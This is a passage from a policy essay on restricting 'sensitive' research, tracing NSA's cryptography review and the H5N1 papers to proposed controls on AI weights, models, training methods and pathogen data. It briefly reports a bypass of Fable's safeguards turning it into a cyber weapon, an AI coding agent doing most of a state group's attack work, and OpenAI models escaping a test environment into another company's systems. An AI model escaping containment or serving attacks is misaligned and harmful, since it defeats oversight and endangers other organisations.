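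NSA's prepublication review of cryptography papers faded instead. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, wrote a paper on fast encryption software for Xerox. Xerox executives said that NSA had asked the company not to publish it, although an NSA spokeswoman had no record of a review. One of Merkle's reviewers gave the paper to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites worldwide. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that Gilmore had broken no criminal law. The spokeswoman said NSA approved about 93% of the papers it received, so its rate of objection may have risen slightly since 1984.

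It is unclear when the review ended. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) described it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Banisar's *Stopping Science* (1999) reported that almost no cryptographers submitted papers unless they had a relationship with NSA. Inman recalled that the system lasted for a decade and then "fell apart" because of an "explosion" of uses for cryptography. These accounts are compatible if NSA kept offering reviews after most researchers had stopped asking for them.

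The growth of the field ended the conditions Wallerstein had described. A newcomer designing security for a bank had no particular relationship with NSA, and persuading one author to withdraw a paper achieved less when many others were working on the same problem.

NSA also made cooperation harder than necessary. Hellman had once tried to find out which topics he should avoid, but the agency's staff would not tell him. Pierce cites a more successful voluntary system from the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship gave the press a narrow code listing the kinds of military information that might help the enemy, and compliance was generally good. The First World War version had largely failed because newspapers outside the scheme printed what the others held back. Wartime loyalty must have helped in the 1940s, but editors also knew what the government wanted them to leave out.

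The cryptography review failed the test of stability because it fell out of use. Its lapse may not have done much harm. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments had adopted the new codes more slowly than he expected, so NSA lost less intelligence than he had feared. Looking back, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make good codes available to protect American companies.

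### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health wrote papers about H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

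On 20 December 2011 the government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of mostly outside scientists, had advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would find a way to give the full text to people with a legitimate need for it, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds and poultry. The journals did not have to follow this advice, but they were willing to consider it if the people who needed the details could get them.

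The board was proposing a middle category for just two papers, open only to approved readers, but the government had no lawful way to run it. Many of those readers were abroad. Details that the journals withheld might have lost the export exemption for fundamental research, so sending them abroad would have required licences. If a federal agency kept the full papers and gave out copies, it might also have had to release the papers to anyone who filed a Freedom of Information Act request.

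Classification would have dealt with the requests but kept the results from most of the foreign scientists who needed them. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had the power to classify information, a power that several heads of research agencies had gained in 2001 and 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the American government could not easily keep secret work that a Dutch scientist had done in Rotterdam and already described at a conference.

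In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly influenza experts, who preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full. The American board met again in late March. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's main results. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

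The board reversed itself partly because there was no secure system for sharing the papers. The authors had also clarified how dangerous their viruses were, and the board had heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help with surveillance. Still, the board might have kept insisting on redaction, at least in Fouchier's case, if such a system had been ready.

American policy since then has focused on the experiments. In March 2012 the government told agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. Officials could still ask for redactions or classify the work, but only if milder measures were not enough. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it did, President Donald Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within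 120 days, and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

Reviewing an experiment in advance avoids the problem of a finished paper that too many people have already seen. But it can stop useful research. Like the contract terms the Corson panel favoured, it also depends on someone predicting what the research will find.

### Why labels spread

Officials do not have to be secretive or foolish to mark too many documents. Suppose an official would suffer 100 units of blame if an unmarked document leaked and did harm, while marking it costs the official 1 unit of effort. The official will mark the document if

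*chance of harm × 100 > 1*

which means whenever the chance is above 1%.

But readers also lose something, say 20 units, when they cannot see the document. If a leak would also do the public 100 units of harm, marking is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 21%. Documents with a chance between 1% and 21% should therefore stay open, but the official will mark them.

These numbers are invented for illustration. If the chances of harm were spread evenly between zero and 25%, the official would mark 96% of the documents, although only 16% should be marked. Real documents are probably bunched near the bottom of that range, so officials would mark fewer of them, but a larger share of the markings would be mistakes.

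The model explains the spread of SBU well, because almost anyone could apply the label and the burden fell on readers. It also fits how agencies responded to the Computer Security Act. They had to write a plan for every system they called sensitive, and they were slow to use the label.

The model explains less about the nuclear category. An official who fails to mark a drawing of a plutonium store could face enormous blame, so the model predicts heavy marking. The law does little to change that incentive, but it limits marking to three subjects, so even a worried official cannot mark a harvest forecast. Within those subjects, the model predicts too many markings, but outsiders cannot easily check this without public figures on how often the category is used.

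NSA would also have faced a lot of blame if a paper had exposed American codes, yet it challenged fewer than 5% of the papers it had received by 1984. The model can account for this because, to object, NSA had to assign an expert, give reasons and use up some of the goodwill that kept papers coming. If that burden were 10 units per objection instead of 1, NSA would object only when the chance of harm was above 10%. But the model covers only the official's decision, so it can't explain why the review faded. Authors decided for themselves whether to submit, and many eventually saw no reason to.

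In the influenza case, board members could expect severe blame if someone used the papers to start a pandemic. In December, recommending redaction seemed to have few drawbacks because they could assume that the government would get the details to the right people. By March they could see the drawbacks of withholding the details, and most of them changed their minds. The new evidence also gave them reason to do so, so the case is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it.

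The model also leaves out the blame that officials can face for withholding too much. After the attacks of September 2001, critics accused agencies of failing to share what they knew about terrorists. An official who expects such criticism has a reason to leave a document unmarked, but the criticism usually comes only after a disaster, because most readers never find out what they have missed.

### Would officials classify more without a middle category?

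Supporters of a middle category can use the same reasoning. An official who fears a leak and has no mild label available may classify the document instead, as some officials admitted to the 1997 secrecy commission, and that is worse for readers. Knezo wrote that agencies might classify more basic research now that several of their heads had the power to. But she also reported that some critics thought the government should simply classify whatever needed protection.

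Suppose, extending the illustration, that classifying a document imposes a burden of 5 units on the official, from paperwork and safes, and 60 on readers. With no middle category, the official classifies anything with a chance of harm above 5%. Now add a label that burdens the official by only 1 unit and protects against blame just as well. Documents above 5% move from classified to labelled, which reduces the burden on readers by 40 units each. But documents between 1% and 5%, which used to be open, also get the label, which adds 20 units each. Whether readers are better off overall depends on how many documents fall in each group.

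Readers benefit overall only if the number of documents the label keeps from being classified is more than half the number it removes from public access. With 100 documents above 5% and 1,000 between 1% and 5%, readers would gain 4,000 units and lose 20,000. In practice the balance may be even worse, because few officials can classify documents, while almost any employee could apply a label like SBU. A label reserved for documents that an official would otherwise have classified could serve readers much better.

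The nuclear law lets the Energy Department restrict weapon design information that the government no longer classes as a nuclear secret. The department can therefore declassify a subject and still withhold the details that would help someone build a bomb. Without this option, cautious officials would have more reason to keep the whole subject secret. But the same clause also lets the department restrict information that it declassified long ago, so the public can lose access to it.

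The influenza case counts against the argument for a middle category. When redaction proved unworkable, the government had the power to classify the papers, but they came out in full. Classification would have been almost useless there, though, because one author was in the Netherlands and the results were already circulating. The argument is stronger for a report that has never left an agency, because an official can classify it much more easily.

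## What would a middle category for AI research have to settle?

Most advanced AI research has never been inside a government agency, so an official can't classify it as easily as an internal report that was never released. Private companies pay for it, store it on their own computers and publish only part of it. NSDD-189 offers little guidance on this work because it covers only federally funded research.

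No American law creates a general middle category for AI research. Officials and researchers have proposed or tried narrower restrictions, including limits on model files, the use of running models, training methods, safety test results and the biological data that some models learn from. A few have had legal force, but most are only suggestions in papers and essays.

### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers set during its training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department put some weights under export control for the first time. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations if the developer had kept the weights private.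 Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* notes that the rule did not control open models, whose weights anyone can download.

A company could check this boundary for itself because developers know roughly how much computing they have used, whereas nobody could measure whether a report might harm "other Federal Government interests". The rule also didn't stop anyone from reading a research paper. Its weakness was that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that new techniques could let people train powerful models with fewer resources. Such models might fall below the threshold.

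The boundary was never tested in practice. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it intended to rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Trump administration thought the rule stifled innovation, and some allies had resented being placed in its middle tier of countries.

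### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tried a much broader restriction. It sent Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the company's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal penalties.

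Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. In 1986, database companies had likewise worried about how to screen out Soviet subscribers.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor, were known to the government before the release, and were present in other public models. Outsiders could not judge who was right because the order contained no standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous.

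The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, yet the order covered foreigners everywhere. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users get answers to their questions but never see the weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on many such answers, a technique called distillation. But export rules let companies share finished program code with foreigners in the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original source code from it.

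On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos and Fable, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued.

The order lasted 18 days, while the Poindexter directive lasted four and a half months. One likely reason is that the order's harm was immediate and obvious. Businesses lost a tool in the middle of their work, whereas a reader who never receives a "sensitive" report may not know it exists. The government also got tighter safeguards in return when Fable came back.

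Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could act more predictably by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a temporary control that applies to every developer. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

### NSA's classified threshold

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary arrangement for AI developers. NSA's director decides how capable a model must be in cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model", and officials measure that capability with a classified process. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence.

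NSA gained authority in 1984 over systems that held an undefined kind of information, and in 2026 it gained the power to write the definition, which the public cannot read. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its AI framework by the August deadline and then refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. NSA's deputy director had meanwhile said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

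Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A published test might show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But evaluators can report how dangerous a model is without publishing a working attack, as British and American government institutes did in July 2026 when they released an assessment of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 test flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of about 20.

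### Training methods

Several papers propose restricting knowledge of how to build more capable AI, but none of these proposals has legal force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that governments and developers may need to limit the publication of high-risk "algorithmic secrets". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would require high-risk organisations and researchers to submit their results to an authority before publishing.

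*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit some research, including work on more efficient AI chips. Under Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, an international body would decide which research to control and which to ban. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research.

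NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers was much milder, and NSA could at least understand the papers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that AI researchers lack a strong basis for predicting how changes in a model's development will affect its abilities. A reviewer of AI papers would therefore often have to guess, and one who feared blame would probably hold back any paper they were unsure about.

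In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a firmer option, classifying AI research under a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, and conclude that Congress would have to pass such a law. Courts would then treat a ban on publication as a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article was dangerous enough to stop, but stopping a paper on faster training would be harder to justify, because the harm would depend on what somebody later built. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

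*Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, a Justice Department opinion from the early 1980s, advised that courts might well strike down a broad licensing scheme for technical data, but that the government could restrict far more disclosures if it punished them afterward. That approach would help the government in court, but it would not help an author who had to guess what was forbidden, as the speakers in San Diego did.

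### Biological data

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) makes the most carefully limited proposal. It proposes that governments, research funders and other organisations restrict a narrow set of pathogen data that could help AI models do harm, keep almost all other data open, and reassess the restrictions regularly. Data would be sorted into levels by the dangerous abilities a model could learn from it, with stricter controls at each higher level.

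Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the data, but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. Some AI companies already leave viral data out of training, but Pannu says they have to guess which data matters because no expert-backed guidance exists. If the excluded data is still online, someone else can add it to an open model later.

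Other proposals put the boundary elsewhere. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would restrict access to the tools themselves, based on each tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, considers it an open question whether data controls should cover only human pathogens.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an essay favorable to the data proposal, raises the best objection to it. In January 2020, scientists around the world began work on tests and vaccines as soon as Chinese researchers posted the new virus's genome. A committee that took three weeks to approve each reader would have done great damage. Any such scheme needs a way to release data quickly in an outbreak, even though officials would be most afraid to release it then.

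None of these proposals is law, and NSDD-189 might prevent a federal agency from adopting one. Much pathogen research is federally funded and fundamental, so the directive would probably require a statute before an agency could restrict how scientists reported it. Private AI companies could accept similar restrictions without a statute.

A middle category already works on a small scale. *Science* rejected the first version of a paper by Microsoft researchers on AI and biosecurity because it was too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025). The researchers then arranged for a nonprofit to judge each person's request for the sensitive data and methods. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes this as a tiered system, which *Science* had never used before. The Freedom of Information Act applies only to federal agencies, so a private nonprofit avoids one obstacle that the government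 faced in the H5N1 case, but a reader it refuses cannot use the act to request the material from it.

### The questions of the 1980s

The 2025 rule on weights and the proposal on pathogen data are the strongest candidates, because each covers something specific. They fare differently on the questions critics asked about the Poindexter directive.

| Question | Closed weights (2025 rule) | Pathogen data (2026 proposal) |
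|---|---|---|
| List or harm test? | A technical threshold | A harm test that sorts data into levels |
| Who decides what is covered? | The Commerce Department | Governments, funders and other organisations |
| Who bears the cost? | Developers and foreign customers | Researchers who need the data |
| Who hears an appeal? | The Commerce Department | Depends on who adopts it |
| When does it end? | No fixed date | Regular reassessment |
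| What does it restrict? | Transfer of a file | Access to data |

The rule on weights has the clearer definition, but its threshold could become outdated as training becomes more efficient. The pathogen proposal tracks the danger more closely but requires more judgement. Officials could limit that judgement by publishing a list of covered data sets, as the CUI registry does for its categories. They would also need someone other than the original reviewer to hear complaints, since a biologist loses more from a refusal than the reviewer does.

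Neither scheme covers most of what AI companies keep secret. In the 1980s, officials wanted to restrict reports that people could already read. AI companies now keep many training techniques secret for commercial reasons, and customers use closed models over the internet without receiving the weights, so the government does not need a "sensitive" label to stop this information from being published.

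Companies might need a middle category before they share their secrets, so creating one could give more people access than have it now. A company could show its test results to the government, or to a hospital that has to defend its computers, if it trusted them not to pass the results to competitors. The June executive order already offers confidentiality to developers who let the government examine their models.

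A middle category could also give companies a respectable excuse for withholding research. An official who marks a document gains only protection from blame, while a company that withholds a technique may gain a lead over its rivals. If companies could decide for themselves which findings were too dangerous to share, they might also withhold embarrassing ones. An outside reviewer would have to check those decisions, and the company should probably pay for the review.

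### A leak in October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, provided a small test of withholding information for a limited time. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. PHP's developers planned to announce the flaws and release the fixes together. The details leaked a day early, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*.

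*PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) report that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes appeared. Either someone had already revealed the flaws or an attacker had found them independently.

The delay was still useful because it gave the developers time to prepare fixes. If the flaws had been published at once, attackers could have used them before website owners had a fix to install. But many more attempts to exploit the flaws followed soon after the release, and many servers were running outdated versions. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP. Warning them in advance would have helped, but every additional person who knew could have leaked the secret.

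Independent discovery also limits how long secrecy can last. Suppose someone else has a 10% chance each week of finding a withheld flaw. The chance that the flaw stays secret is about 66% after four weeks and 6% after six months. The 10% rate is invented, but the example shows why a short delay can be worth much more per week than a long one. The chance of rediscovery is probably rising as more people search for flaws with AI.

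The 30 days in the June order could work the same way. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws, the companies that run power grids and banks can use it to fix their systems before attackers get it. No similar fix exists for a training technique or a dataset on dangerous viruses. Officials could set a date to review a restriction on either, but could not promise that the danger would be over by then.

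### Restrict, classify or publish?

Supporters of a middle category have better evidence of harm than the government could show the Corson panel. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, by the company's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. But the attackers used a commercial product and needed no secret research, so the case supports restricting who can use dangerous AI abilities much more than restricting who can read papers.

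Better security might prevent more harm than limits on who may read research. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment with reduced safeguards and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Keeping research papers from foreigners would not have stopped that. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) calls for military-grade security for high-risk models, which would protect the weights from theft without restricting what anyone may read.

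Plain classification still has the advantages that made universities prefer it in 1985. It suits the government's own discoveries, such as a working attack that NSA finds while testing a model. It would disrupt company research much more, because the staff would need clearances. Rozenshtein warns that even a control limited to weights could shut out some of the foreign researchers needed to fix a model's problems and make it harder for American companies to recruit others.

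Supporters of openness argue that restrictions would fail. The government's limits on exporting strong encryption had largely collapsed by 2000 because researchers published the knowledge and programmers shared the software. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that engineers take their expertise with them when they change jobs, even if they have signed confidentiality agreements. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* describes a letter in which security experts warned that the Fable order weakened them while similar abilities remained available elsewhere.

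The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further, arguing that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. That is too strong for closed models, since their weights sit on particular servers and Anthropic cut off access worldwide within hours. It had much more trouble cutting off only the people the government was worried about. Once a file leaks, as the weights of Meta's LLaMA did in March 2023, nobody can recall it.

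The value of a restriction depends on how far behind everyone else is. In the assessment of Kimi K3, the open model completed a simulated attack on a company's network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. So in July 2026, keeping the closed models' weights private still denied attackers some capability, though perhaps not for long. Officials would find it much harder to show that restricting a training method had a similar effect, because they could not easily tell whether rival companies had already found the method and kept quiet.
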